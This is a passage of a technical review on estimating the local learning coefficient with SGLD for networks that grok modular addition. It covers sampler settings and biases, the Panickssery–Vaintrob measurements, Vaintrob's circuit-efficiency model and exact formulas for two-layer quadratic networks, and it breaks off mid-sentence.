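In the same quadratic model, a poorly chosen step size or too short a chain biases λ̂. The total pull along one direction has strength a = nβh + γ. Each SGLD step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εa/2 and adds noise, so the long-run variance is 1/(a(1 − εa/4)) instead of 1/a. A large step therefore makes λ̂ too high, and if εa reaches 4, the chain diverges. The variance also takes about 1/(εa) steps to build up from zero, which is longest in soft directions, where a is smallest. A small step or a short chain therefore makes λ̂ too low.

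The best evidence that the method can work comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinearity between them. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficients of randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the formula. They set γ = 1, used between 100,000 and a million data points, ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last tenth of each chain. They retuned the step size for each range of network sizes, but some chains still diverged.

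*From Global to Local* (2025) uses the same networks to compare samplers. A version of SGLD that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients performed best. The paper notes that no theory yet explains why such samplers recover local information in degenerate landscapes.

The experiments on linear networks are very different from the ones on grokking. With β = 1/log n, nβ was between about 8,700 and 72,000, so γ/nβ was at most about 0.0001. Chain length was a tighter limit, because 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ are only enough to spread the samples along directions with h above roughly 0.02. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which also made the loss steeper than inputs of 0 and 1 would. The agreement on linear networks therefore doesn't show that λ̂ is close to λ in a grokking experiment.

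### Settings in the grokking studies

Three studies that estimated the LLC on modular addition all used p = 53 and trained on 40 percent of the pairs. Besides Cullen and colleagues and Lakkapragada, they include Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, who compared the LLC with a measure of how many features a network represents. Their sampler settings differed:

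| Setting | Cullen and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues | Lakkapragada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| nβ | 30 | 2 | not reported |
| γ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chains | 3 | 2 | not reported |
| Samples | 600 per chain, after 100 burn-in steps | 500 across the chains | 500 steps |
| γ/nβ | 0.17 | 2.5 | unknown |
| Count for h = 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | unknown |

The absolute values of λ̂ are not comparable across these studies because the settings and networks differ. A bowl with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 has λ = 500, but a fully converged chain would give a λ̂ of 429 at the settings of Cullen and colleagues and 143 at those of Bereska and colleagues. The network in the main experiment by Cullen and colleagues had about 163,000 weights, while the network used by Bereska and colleagues in theirs had about 4,300.

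Chain length widens the gap. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and nβ = 30, the variance along a direction with h = 1 takes about 290 steps to build up. If every step after burn-in counts as a draw, the average over the 600 draws is 0.30 instead of 0.43 for this direction, and 0.005 instead of 0.03 for h = 0.01. With the larger step of Bereska and colleagues, the variance builds up in fewer than 70 steps in every direction. The missing β matters a lot for Lakkapragada because, at this step size, the chain would diverge along any direction with curvature above about 8 if nβ = 160, while the limit is above 600 if nβ = 2.

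The scale of the loss also affects λ̂, because multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. If one program averages the squared errors over the 53 outputs and another sums them, nβ = 30 in the first is equivalent to nβ ≈ 0.57 in the second.

Cullen and colleagues changed only the sampler's γ and step size for the same trained model, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. λ̂ followed a log-linear relationship with γ, which they attribute to the larger volume that the sampler can reach as γ falls. The quadratic formula predicts a similar pattern when most directions are soft, meaning that nβh is much smaller than γ. Each soft direction contributes about nβh/(2γ), so a tenfold increase in γ cuts its contribution tenfold, while the contribution of a stiff direction would hardly change. A strong dependence on γ therefore suggests that λ̂ comes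 largely from directions that contribute only part of their full value.

For this reason, Cullen and colleagues kept the settings fixed and interpreted only relative values. That is necessary, but it does not guarantee the right order. Suppose that solution A has 100 directions with h = 10, solution B has 300 with h = 0.1, and all other directions are flat. The true coefficients are 50 and 150. With γ = 5, the estimates would be:

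| | nβ = 2 | nβ = 30 | nβ = 160 | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 40 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Solution B | 6 | 56 | 114 | 150 |

At nβ = 2, B appears much more degenerate than A, although it is actually less degenerate. Memorizing and Fourier solutions may differ in curvature as well as in λ, so a gap in λ̂ at one setting could reflect either difference.

A sweep over β can reveal such a reversal. Timaeus' *devinterp package*, which Cullen and colleagues used, can run the estimator over a grid of step sizes and values of β. If λ̂ stays constant over a wide range of β, few directions have curvatures near the threshold. Bereska and colleagues chose their settings from a grid of 25 combinations and kept nβ below 100 so that λ̂ would not depend on β. The post *memorization generalization in practice* proposes treating the whole curve of λ̂ against temperature as the result, because different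 parts of a network's solution may appear at different temperatures.

### The training loss or the whole table

The estimator has to use the training loss because a memorizing solution doesn't minimize the full-table loss. With the full-table loss, the sampler can reach weights with lower loss than w₀, which can make λ̂ negative.

Adding a slope g to one direction of the quadratic model shows how large this effect is. The samples then centre on a displacement of −nβg/(nβh + γ) instead of zero, and the direction's contribution to λ̂ becomes

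½ nβh/a − ((nβg)²/a)(1 − nβh/(2a)), where a = nβh + γ.

The first term is the usual count, and the second is never positive. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, a direction with slope 0.1 and no curvature contributes −1.8. It would take more than four directions with curvature 1 to offset this. A large negative λ̂ would reflect the slope of the loss at w₀ rather than degeneracy.

A Fourier solution that fits the whole table exactly minimizes both the training loss and the full-table loss, but its λ may differ between them. Any weights with a low full-table loss also have a low training loss, up to a constant factor. The region of low full-table loss is therefore smaller than the region of low training loss, and its λ is at least as high. Comparing a memorizing solution's λ on the training pairs with a Fourier solution's λ on the whole table would count more constraints for the Fourier solution.

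The training pairs are a fixed set with exact answers, so the average over them has no sampling error. The number of pairs n affects the estimator only through the product nβ, and β = 1/log n no longer has a special role. The LLC is the value that λ̂ approaches as nβ grows with γ fixed.

Exact answers also leave the scale of the loss undetermined. Squared error corresponds to a probability model in which the answers have Gaussian noise, and the variance of that noise sets the scale. Halving the variance doubles the loss, which has the same effect as doubling nβ. Because the data have no noise from which to estimate the variance, the experimenter has to choose it.

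### Weight decay, cross-entropy and unfinished training

Even when the estimate uses the training loss, w₀ may not be a minimum of that loss, for example because of weight decay. If training minimizes L + (η/2)|w|², it stops where the gradient of L is −ηw₀ rather than zero. In the quadratic model, this gradient lowers λ̂ by at most (nβη|w₀|)²/γ. With nβ = 30, γ = 5 and |w₀| = 100, the bound is 0.0002 for η = 10⁻⁵, the decay that Cullen and colleagues used as their baseline, and 180 for η = 0.01.

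In experiments on image classifiers, Lau and colleagues left out the decay term and sampled the original loss. Cullen and colleagues instead recommend a weak prior that matches the decay used in training. In the quadratic model, such a prior cancels the slope exactly if its pull towards zero is nβη times the weights. It also adds nβη to the pull along every direction, so it acts like a larger γ.

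Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, so the volume law doesn't apply at any trained checkpoint. The sampler still returns a number, but it depends on how confident the network is. For a single weight w with loss log(1 + e^(−w)), the curvature is 0.0066 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, λ̂ falls from about 0.012 to 0.00014, although the model's answer is the same at both points. A fall in λ̂ under cross-entropy may therefore mean only that the outputs have grown.

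Checkpoints from the middle of training can have both a nonzero gradient and negative curvature. In the quadratic model, a direction with curvature h = −0.1 contributes −0.75 to λ̂ at nβ = 30 and γ = 5. If the curvature is below −γ/(nβ), the pull towards w₀ is too weak to hold the samples, which move away until the loss starts to rise again. A negative λ̂ is a clear sign of negative curvature, but a positive λ̂ can also be too low, because positive contributions from high-curvature directions may outweigh the negative ones.

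A larger γ keeps the sampler near the checkpoint, but Lau and colleagues warn that it can outweigh the loss gradient, so that λ̂ no longer reflects the local geometry. They recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and running longer chains with smaller steps. In their image experiments, they tuned the settings once per set of runs and removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand. Another option is to restrict the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint, which removes the initial slope but not the effect of negative curvature.

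*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring a different volume, that of the nearby weights whose output probabilities stay close to the checkpoint's. The difference in output probabilities is always smallest at the checkpoint, whether or not the checkpoint minimizes the training loss, so the method needs no localizing term, which the paper calls ad hoc. The method also needs far fewer samples than SGLD, but it estimates a volume at a chosen tolerance, not the exponent λ.

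## Measurements on fully trained networks

At a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated the learning coefficient for networks that had learned modular addition and for networks of the same design that had learned a table of random answers, which they could only memorize. They sampled around the final weights, which avoids most of the problems with mid-training checkpoints. The estimate λ̂ grew in proportion to p for modular addition and roughly in proportion to p² for the random tables.

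### Addition and random tables

Each network turned the two input numbers into vectors, passed them through a single layer and returned a score for every possible answer. Panickssery and Vaintrob tried three sizes of this architecture, with the largest more than three times the smallest, and reported a range of about 500 to 8,000 neurons. For a given architecture, the number of weights grew in proportion to p. For addition, they used primes from 23 to 53, and each plotted value came from five runs.

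On addition, λ̂ was very close to 8p. Panickssery and Vaintrob had calculated a minimum of 4p for this architecture, which matches the number of values stored for one frequency. They had expected measurement and theory to differ by more than a factor of ten, because real networks never reach an ideal minimum. They suggest that λ̂ was twice the calculated minimum because the nearby low-loss weights all implement at least two frequencies. λ̂ was slightly higher in larger networks, but it grew more slowly than network size.

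For the memorizing networks, they drew a random commutative operation, in which (a, b) and (b, a) share an answer but the answers are otherwise arbitrary. They trained on 80 percent of the table. The table size p doesn't need to be prime for a random operation, so they used multiples of 5 up to 40. For p up to 25, λ̂ was almost exactly the number of training pairs, 0.8p², plus a constant. Above 25 the quadratic fit got worse, and they trust the range from 5 to 25 most. They attribute the worse fit to the network size, since the number of pairs grows like p² and the number of weights only like p. Because λ is at most half the number of weights, it could not have kept growing quadratically.

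The two fitted curves, without the constant, give these values:

| Size | 8p | 0.8p² | Networks trained at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 20 | random table |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | random table |
| 23 | 184 | 423 | addition |
| 25 | 200 | 500 | random table |
| 40 | 320 | 1,280 | random table, poor fit |
| 53 | 424 | 2,247 | addition |

At p = 23, the memorizing value is 2.3 times the value for addition. The trusted ranges overlap only between 23 and 25, and the experiments share no size there, because 23 is not a multiple of 5 and 25 is not prime. The random tables of sizes 30 to 40 also gave higher estimates than addition, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on a single pair of neighbouring points. The size of the gap at p = 53 is an extrapolation.

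The curves cross at p = 10, and below that a table would have the lower coefficient. This is plausible, since a table of size 5 has only 20 training entries and storing a single frequency takes 20 values. But the smallest addition network had p = 23, and the crossing is sensitive to the constant in the quadratic fit. A constant of −50 would move the crossing to about 14, and any constant above 20 would remove it.

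The quantity 0.8p² counts training entries, rather than bits of information or independent answers. An entry in a table of size 25 takes log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits, twice as many as an entry in a table of size 5, so from size 5 to size 25 the number of training entries grows 25-fold and the number of bits 50-fold. At size 25, the 500 training pairs include many mirror images, and only about 308 of the answers are independent. A network that treated both inputs alike could store each mirrored answer once, so the factor 0.8 makes sense only if the networks fitted (a, b) and (b, a) separately.

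The half-rank rule gives yet another number, because with squared loss and enough weights, a table with N training pairs can have an effective dimension of Np, or 12,500 at size 25. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives the correct answer, which is one number per pair, so N is a more natural count for that loss. The match with 0.8p² is therefore an observed pattern with a plausible explanation, but it does not confirm a formula for λ.

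### Effective dimension or half of it

Panickssery and Vaintrob write the low-loss volume as a power d/2 of the tolerance and call d the learning coefficient, whereas most of the literature uses the exponent itself, λ = d/2. Their predicted minimum of 4p is therefore an effective dimension, equivalent to λ = 2p.

The estimator of Lau and colleagues returns λ, which is half the effective dimension. If the hackathon code applies their formula as published, λ̂ = 8p corresponds to an effective dimension of 16p, which is four times the predicted minimum instead of twice. The random tables would then have an effective dimension of 1.6p², or two for each training pair instead of one. If the code doubles the output, the agreement is as good as Panickssery and Vaintrob report. The ratio between the curves, the crossing point and the rates of growth are the same either way.

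Even without this ambiguity, the slope of 8 would be weaker evidence than the straight line. λ̂ counts only directions that are stiff enough at the chosen nβ and γ, so different settings could have given a slope of 4 or 16. Panickssery and Vaintrob say the agreement holds for an appropriate choice of settings.

The sampler's error may also have differed between the two kinds of network. When the loss is an average over all N training pairs, a weight change that affects only one pair has its curvature divided by N. A change to the vector for one input number affects about 2/p of the pairs. At p = 23, with 423 training pairs, 1/N is 0.0024 and 2/p is 0.087. Directions that adjust a single table entry therefore tend to have much lower curvature, and λ̂ is more likely to miss them. This bias would make λ̂ too low for the memorizing networks, so it can't explain why their estimates were higher.

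### Random labels in place of a memorizing phase

A network that fits a random table must have memorized it, so random tables isolate memorization. The experimenter can also keep training until the loss is close to zero, whereas in a grokking run the memorizing phase ends when the network starts to generalize. The learning coefficient of a network trained on a random table may therefore differ from that of a network in the memorizing phase.

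One reason for doubt is that the two networks compared in the hackathon minimize different losses, while the proposed account of grokking compares two basins of the same training loss. A memorizing solution for addition might also have a lower learning coefficient than one for random answers, because the labels for addition have structure that the network can partly use. Swaroop's reconstruction experiment suggests that the hidden weights pick up some of this structure.

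Differences in final loss could also cause the gap. Under cross-entropy, λ̂ can fall just because a network becomes more confident. Larger random tables were hard to fit, so those networks may have stopped at a higher loss, where the loss curves more sharply along the same directions and λ̂ is larger. Panickssery and Vaintrob found the estimates better and less noisy when the loss was very close to zero, and their addition networks also converged less well for primes above 50.

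Random labels do carry some information about real runs. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used them to measure training speed instead of geometry. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo p and recorded how long each took to reach 99 percent accuracy on the other half. They then recorded how long the same models took to fit random labels with the same total number of bits. As model size increased, memorization time fell faster than generalization time. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the smallest size at which all ten seeds showed delayed generalization, although with a systematic offset.

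In the same experiment, some models had an estimated capacity well above the information in the division table and still generalized without delay. A network that can memorize a table of that size does not necessarily do so when a rule is available, so the solution it finds on random labels may not resemble any stage of its training on the division table. Song and Ye note that some memorization may occur while a network learns to generalize, and they leave the interference between the two processes to future work.

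A closer control would be a network that memorizes the addition table itself without generalizing. Training with too little weight decay can produce one, as Pearce and colleagues saw on their binary-digit task. The experimenter could estimate its coefficient near zero loss, restart training from the same weights with more weight decay, and estimate the coefficient again after the network generalizes. Both estimates would use the same architecture, training pairs and labels, so only the weights would differ. Training a third network on the same pairs with shuffled answers would show how much of the original gap came from the labels.

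Lakkapragada made part of this comparison with the hackathon architecture at p = 53. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and the experiment recorded λ̂ for each of them before and after grokking. This design holds the labels and the loss fixed. But the earlier estimate comes from a network whose weights are still changing, so a nonzero gradient and negative curvature bias it. Any of the other 332 networks that memorized their training pairs and then stopped changing could serve as the missing control.

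### Networks with several circuits

A Fourier solution usually contains several circuits, one for each frequency. Panickssery and Vaintrob counted them by projecting the input vectors onto each frequency's two dimensions and looking for near-perfect circles. At p = 53, the number of circuits varied between 4 and 7 from run to run, while λ̂ stayed within about 10 percent. If each circuit added 4p to the effective dimension, four circuits would give 848 and seven would give 1,484, an increase of 75 percent.

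This result also rules out explaining the slope by the number of circuits. In the usual convention, each circuit contributes 2p to λ, so four circuits would give the measured 8p, but seven would give 14p, which the measurements exclude.

Panickssery and Vaintrob's own explanation is geometric. If a network has learned c circuits but needs only k of them to keep its loss low, and each circuit has a set of weights that implement it exactly, then the low-loss weights are the points that lie in at least k of these sets. They write down an idealized loss with this property. It is a sum over all groups of c − k + 1 circuits, where each term is the product of the squared distances to the sets for the circuits in that group.

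When a network has two circuits and either is enough on its own, the loss is a product of two squared distances, like w₁²w₂², which is zero on a cross. The learning coefficient λ is the same at the centre of the cross, where both circuits are exact, as on the arms, where only one is. This holds for any number of circuits, as long as one is enough.

Panickssery and Vaintrob describe this as a general property of their idealized loss, but it fails when the network needs two circuits out of three. If each distance has one coordinate, the loss is x²y² + x²z² + y²z². Far along the x-axis, both y and z must be smaller than about √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε and λ = 1. At the origin, all three coordinates can be as large as about ε^(1/4), so the volume is proportional to ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4.

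In general, if the circuits occupy separate directions and each imposes 4p conditions, the effective dimension at the point where all c are exact is 4p · c/(c − k + 1):

| Circuits learned | One is enough | Two are enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4p | 8p | 8p |
| 4 | 4p | 5.3p | 16p |
| 7 | 4p | 4.7p | 28p |

The geometric picture therefore predicts little dependence on the number of circuits, provided that most of them are spare. From four circuits to seven, the predicted value falls by about 12 percent if two circuits are enough and stays the same if one is enough. But the picture doesn't predict 8p for those networks, so Panickssery and Vaintrob's explanation of the slope isn't exactly consistent with their explanation of the independence.

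Whether a circuit is spare depends on how much extra loss one tolerates. In He and colleagues' networks, the loss was about 0.57 higher with two frequencies than with four, so two of the four are spare at a tolerance of 1 but not at 0.1. Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a network with several circuits tends to have a much lower loss than a simple combination of its parts would suggest. The true λ describes the limit of zero tolerance, where no circuit that lowers the loss is spare. The independence is therefore probably a property of λ̂ at a particular scale.

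They also expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only when regularization, the pressure towards small weights, is moderate. Their simple statistical model predicts that with strong regularization, each circuit is small and the coefficient should be multiplied by the number of circuits. With weak regularization, the circuits are large and the estimate should become degenerate. This agrees with how λ̂ behaves under cross-entropy, because a network with small circuits needs all of them for a good margin, while very large outputs leave the loss nearly flat. Training at several levels of weight decay and plotting λ̂ against the number of circuits would test the prediction.

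### One network at several loss scales

In 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob returned to these results with a more general model, in which a single network can contain both table-like and rule-like circuits. His first post in the series uses French verbs as an example. The rule for regular verbs covers many cases at once, while each irregular verb takes extra memory and improves accuracy only slightly. Irregular verbs appear in both the training and test data, so comparing training and test accuracy doesn't show which knowledge is rule-like. Vaintrob instead ranks circuits by efficiency, which is how much they improve performance relative to their complexity.

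Later posts define a circuit's complexity as minus the logarithm of the probability that random weights implement it, and its learning coefficient as its complexity divided by the reduction in log loss. If a fraction e^(−C) of the weights implements a circuit, and the circuit multiplies the loss by e^(−s), then the volume at tolerance ε = e^(−s) is ε^(C/s), so the ratio C/s corresponds to λ in the volume law.

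For modular addition, a Fourier circuit has complexity proportional to p and improves the answers on all pairs, so its ratio of complexity to loss reduction is proportional to p. Memorizing one pair has a fixed complexity but improves only one answer out of N, which lowers the log loss by about 1/N. Its ratio is therefore proportional to N, or to p² when the training set is a fixed share of all pairs. These are the two growth rates from 2023. The model gives only the rates, so the constants 8 and 0.8 must be measured.

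The ratio also stays the same when a network adds circuits of equal efficiency, because complexity and log-loss reduction grow in proportion. That would explain the results for four to seven frequencies without any spare circuits. However, it requires each circuit to multiply the loss by the same factor, and in the networks of He and colleagues the factor varied. Log loss fell by 1.0 from one frequency to two, by 1.5 per frequency from two to four, and by about 4.2 per frequency from four to eleven. If every frequency added the same complexity, the later ones would be more efficient, and the coefficient would depend on how many frequencies the network already had.

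In Vaintrob's model, training tends to find circuits of low complexity first, so a network can begin with table entries even though they are inefficient. Raising the sampling temperature, which lowers nβ, removes the least efficient circuits first, starting with the table entries. In a network that contains both table entries and Fourier circuits, λ̂ should therefore be high at large nβ, where individual entries still affect the estimate, and drop to the value of the Fourier circuits at smaller nβ. The same network could then give an estimate near either of the 2023 curves, depending on nβ.

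According to *memorization generalization in practice*, the coefficient should have flat stretches separated by jumps when plotted against the logarithm of temperature. The height of a flat stretch gives the coefficient of a group of circuits, and its length gives the group's total reduction in log loss. The post places the usual temperature just above the scale of memorization, so a standard estimate describes only the least efficient circuits that still do better than memorizing. Dmitry Vaintrob explains that circuits less efficient than these are hard to detect because the network can always memorize one more data point instead.

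A reader of the series objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves the LLC unchanged. This is true of λ, but the estimate λ̂ at a finite nβ can change with temperature. A curve of λ̂ against temperature therefore describes how the loss behaves at different scales, not a series of different LLCs.

The jumps would also be gradual. In the quadratic model with fixed γ, nβ must increase 100-fold for a direction's contribution to λ̂ to rise from 9 to 91 percent of its full value. Two groups of directions whose curvatures differ by less than that would produce one long slope instead of two flat stretches. At p = 23, the shares of the data affected by one table entry and by one input number differ by a factor of only about 37, so the two groups may well not separate cleanly.

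Vaintrob has since become more sceptical of the theory behind λ, though not of the measurements. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (Vaintrob, 2025) counts the hackathon result among several good findings that are not properly results of singular learning theory. λ̂ measures how the average loss responds to temperature, which physicists call a heat capacity, and it is meaningful whether or not the loss has a singularity nearby. Singular learning theory makes its exact predictions for a fixed network and an unlimited amount of data. Real networks have so many weights that the amount of data needed for these predictions to hold could be far out of reach. The predictions are also sensitive to small imperfections, because almost any slight change to a singular loss makes it an ordinary one in the limit, apart from directions that the architecture itself leaves flat.

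Vaintrob's main example is modular addition with squared loss. A mean-field analysis, which treats the neurons of a wide network as independent draws from one distribution, predicts how a Bayesian learner behaves on this task and agrees with experiment. To leading order, the free energy in that analysis comes from a fixed contribution per neuron, not from a basin around a singular point. This contribution is an integral over the distribution and need not be rational, whereas λ must be. The analysis suggests that the coefficient is proportional to the number of neurons. Cullen and colleagues found proportional growth in networks with squared activation, but growth was slower in the hackathon networks. The analysis doesn't directly contradict the 2023 measurements, since the architecture was different and Panickssery and Vaintrob reasoned about cross-entropy.

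## Exact formulas for two-layer quadratic networks

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive exact formulas for λ for two kinds of solution to modular addition. Values from these formulas do not depend on a sampler's settings. They first titled the paper *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* and later changed the title to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*.

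The network has the same form as Gromov's, with K neurons, squared activations and no biases. Each neuron has a vector w of 2p input weights and a vector v of p output weights. The loss is the squared error after subtracting each output's average over the examples, so fitting a constant does not lower the loss.

### The free directions of one neuron

For an input x, a neuron's activation is (w·x)² = xᵀ(wwᵀ)x. The neuron adds v_c times this activation to output c, so its contribution to the outputs is fully determined by the p matrices v_c wwᵀ, which Cullen and colleagues write together as v⊗(wwᵀ). Summing these matrices over all neurons gives one symmetric matrix Q_c for each output, and output c is xᵀQ_c x.

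Different weights can produce the same term v⊗(wwᵀ). For example, doubling w and dividing v by four leaves it unchanged. To count the directions that do change the term, Cullen and colleagues split a small change in w into a part perpendicular to w and a part parallel to it. The perpendicular part has 2p − 1 free directions. The parallel part only rescales the term, which a change in v can also do, so it adds none. The vector v adds p, so each neuron has (2p − 1) + p = 3p − 1 free directions.

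The K neurons together have K(3p − 1) free directions, provided that none of them overlap. The theorem guarantees this with three conditions:

1. Every neuron has nonzero input weights and nonzero output weights.
2. The K matrices wwᵀ are linearly independent.
3. Perpendicular changes to the input weights of different neurons never cancel in all p outputs at once.

If the loss is also an ordinary bowl as a function of the matrices Q_c, then λ is half the number of free directions:

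λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, which Cullen and colleagues use for their main training run, the formula gives λ = 80,896, just below half the number of weights (81,408). The solution it describes has almost no degeneracy, since only 1,024 of the network's 162,816 directions are flat under these conditions, one for each neuron's rescaling.

It also can't hold at every width. A symmetric 2p × 2p matrix has p(2p + 1) independent entries, or 5,671 at p = 53, so the 53 matrices have 300,563 independent entries in total and λ can't exceed half of that, about 150,282. Cullen and colleagues prove that very wide networks reach this limit if their matrices wwᵀ span the whole space of symmetric matrices. Their March theorem for narrower networks covers every width below 5,671, but at K = 5,670 its formula would give 447,930. The third condition must therefore fail well before that width.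 The paper's second derivation, based on algebraic geometry, takes the smaller of the formula's value and the limit, so λ stops growing with K at about 1,902 neurons. It assumes that the solution is generic and that the set of functions the architecture can compute has the dimension expected from counting.

### Freezing the first layer

For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues use lazy learning, the first of Tian's three stages of training, in which only the output weights change much. Once the output weights have converged, the hidden layer still receives a weak learning signal that is proportional to the weight decay and points towards useful features.

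The hidden neurons then learn largely independently. Tian shows that each one climbs an energy function,

E(w) = ½ |Ỹᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where X contains the inputs, σ is the activation function and Ỹ contains the targets with their averages removed. The energy is high when the neuron's activation is strongly related to the answers. For addition with odd p and squared activation, every local maximum is a wave with a single frequency. In a third stage the neurons interact. Neurons with similar activations push each other apart, and the learning signal shifts to the frequencies that are still missing.

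Cullen and colleagues model the memorizing solution by freezing the hidden weights W at random values and letting only the output weights V vary. If F is the matrix of activations, with one row for each example and one column for each neuron, the outputs are FV. They depend linearly on V, so the loss is exactly quadratic, and λ is half the rank. Each of the p outputs has its own column of V and contributes the rank of F:

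λ = ½ p · rank(F).

The rank of F is at most K. It is also at most l, the dimension of the space that random neurons' activations can span, and for almost every random W it equals the smaller of the two. Cullen and colleagues do not determine l exactly. They show that it is at least 2p − 1, the rank of the input matrix, because squaring can't reduce the dimension. For widths between 2p − 1 and p², this gives

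p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2,

or 2,783 to 27,136 at p = 53 and K = 1,024.

The upper bound is exact here. Enough random squared neurons span every possible p × p table, so l = p² = 2,809, the rank of F is 1,024, and λ = 27,136. The 1,024 activations are normally still independent on a random sample of 1,124 training pairs, so λ is the same for the training loss.

The theorem also assumes that the frozen network fits the full table. Taken literally, this excludes memorizing solutions, because they are wrong on unseen pairs. The count holds without the assumption, because the curvature of a quadratic loss in V depends on F and not on the labels. However, with the hidden weights frozen, 1,024 output weights for each answer generally can't solve 1,124 equations exactly. At the baseline width and training share, a network that fits every training pair must therefore have moved its hidden weights at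 least a little.

### Why the formulas give the wrong order

The proposed account of grokking requires the Fourier solution to have a lower λ than the memorizing one. The formulas give the opposite order, with 80,896 for the late-stage solution and at most 27,136 for the memorizing one.

In the memorizing calculation only the output weights can change, while in the late-stage calculation all weights can. The output weights contribute 27,136 to both values, and the input weights add 53,760 to the late-stage value, which accounts for the entire gap.

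Freezing describes how the network behaves early in training, but λ depends on the volume of all nearby low-loss weights, whether or not gradient descent would move in those directions. Holding weights fixed therefore gives the coefficient of a smaller model. If the memorizing network's input weights could also vary, and its neurons met the three conditions, the late-stage formula would give it the same 80,896, because the formula does not involve frequencies, rotation or unseen pairs.

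### The limit set by the data

At p = 53, the full table has p² cells with p outputs each, or p³ = 148,877 numbers, so the Jacobian's rank can't exceed 148,877. By the half-rank rule, λ is therefore at most 74,438 at a smooth point, where the rank is constant nearby. The generic value of 80,896 is above this limit, and the formula exceeds it for any width above 942 neurons.

The upper limit on λ is smaller for the training set. Its 1,124 pairs have 59,572 outputs, so λ for the training loss is at most half that number, 29,786, at a smooth point. The formula gives a value above this limit for networks with 378 or more neurons. Subtracting the average of each output, as this loss does, lowers both limits by about 27.

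The conflict arises because the theorem requires every independent change in the matrices Q_c to affect the loss, and modular addition has too few inputs for that. Each input contains only one value of a, so the entries of Q_c that pair two different values of a never affect the output. Each matrix has 5,671 independent entries, but the outputs across the table depend on only 2,809 combinations of them. Cullen and colleagues check separately that every relevant change affects the loss for a smaller network with inputs spread over a sphere. One-hot inputs fail the corresponding test at this width.

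The encoding also adds a flat direction to every neuron. Raising all the weights for a by some amount and lowering all the weights for b by the same amount changes wwᵀ but not the activation on any valid input. A neuron therefore has at most 3p − 2 weight directions that affect the network's output on valid inputs. At K = 1,024, this lowers the generic value only from 80,896 to 80,384, which is still above both limits.

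The same reasoning gives a better estimate of λ for the memorizing solution. If the 1,024 activations are still independent on the training pairs, the output weights alone contribute a rank of 54,272, and the maximum rank on the training data is 59,572. With all weights counted, λ at a smooth memorizing point is therefore between 27,136 and 29,786. Freezing the first layer makes little difference to λ for the training loss, because the output weights alone account for nearly all of the maximum rank. λ at a smooth late-stage solution can't exceed 29,786 either, so much of the apparent reversal comes from applying the late-stage formula where it doesn't hold.

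### Counting only effective neurons

Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a generic reference value. They note that some neurons in a trained network may be inactive or linearly dependent on others, and that K should then be replaced by a smaller effective width. In the March version, they define this as the number of neurons whose output weights are not all zero, which gives

λ = K_eff(3p − 1)/2.

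At p = 53, each effective neuron adds 79 to the late-stage value. This value falls below 27,136 when at most 343 neurons are effective, and below 2,783 when at most 35 are. The relevant threshold is 343 because 27,136 is the exact value for random features. Reaching it would require two thirds of the neurons to drop out. In Swaroop's squared-activation networks, 47 percent of neurons lost their input weights. If the same share dropped out here, about 543 neurons would remain and the value would be 42,897, still above 27,136.

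However, setting a neuron's output weights to zero does not remove its effect on λ. The neuron still activates, so a small change to those weights changes the network's outputs at first order. If all 1,024 activations remain independent, the output weights contribute 27,136 to λ however many of them are zero. Zeroing output weights in this way therefore cannot bring the late-stage value below the memorizing value.

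Setting the input weights to zero works better, because the neuron then adds nothing to the rank. Changes to its weights may still affect the outputs at second order, in which case each of the 2p input directions adds at most ¼ to the learning coefficient, for a total of at most p/2. A neuron adds nothing to the coefficient only if the other neurons can already produce every change that it could. The thresholds of 343 and 35 are therefore the most favourable case for the effective-width argument.

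### What periodic neurons change

A Fourier solution can also have a lower λ if its neurons become linearly dependent while all remain active. In a neuron with a single frequency, the weights for a combine one sine and one cosine, and so do the weights for b. Four numbers therefore determine w, so the matrices wwᵀ for that frequency span at most ten dimensions. With all 26 frequencies at p = 53, at most 260 of these matrices can be independent. A network of 1,024 purely periodic neurons therefore violates the theorem's second condition, and the generic formula doesn't apply to an exact Fourier solution at this width.

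How much does this lower λ? The cleanest comparison freezes the first layer in both networks. Expanding a squared periodic neuron gives a constant and waves in four combinations of the inputs: 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b. Each combination has a sine and a cosine, which makes eight functions per frequency. The 26 frequencies and the shared constant give 209 functions, no matter how many neurons the network has. The rank of F is therefore at most 209, and

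λ ≤ ½ × 53 × 209 ≈ 5,539.

Random features give 27,136 by this count, about five times the value for the Fourier solution. The difference comes from repetition among the neurons' activations and can arise even when every neuron is active.

Unfreezing the first layer raises the rank, because an input weight can change for one value of a without changing for the others. Suppose that every frequency has enough neurons with varied phases. A change s to the weights for a then alters the output for c by an amount proportional to

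cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ) · [cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)] · s(a),

where s can be any function. Changes to the weights for b work the same way. Sorting all the resulting waves by their frequencies in a, b and c, and adding those that the output weights can produce, gives a total rank of

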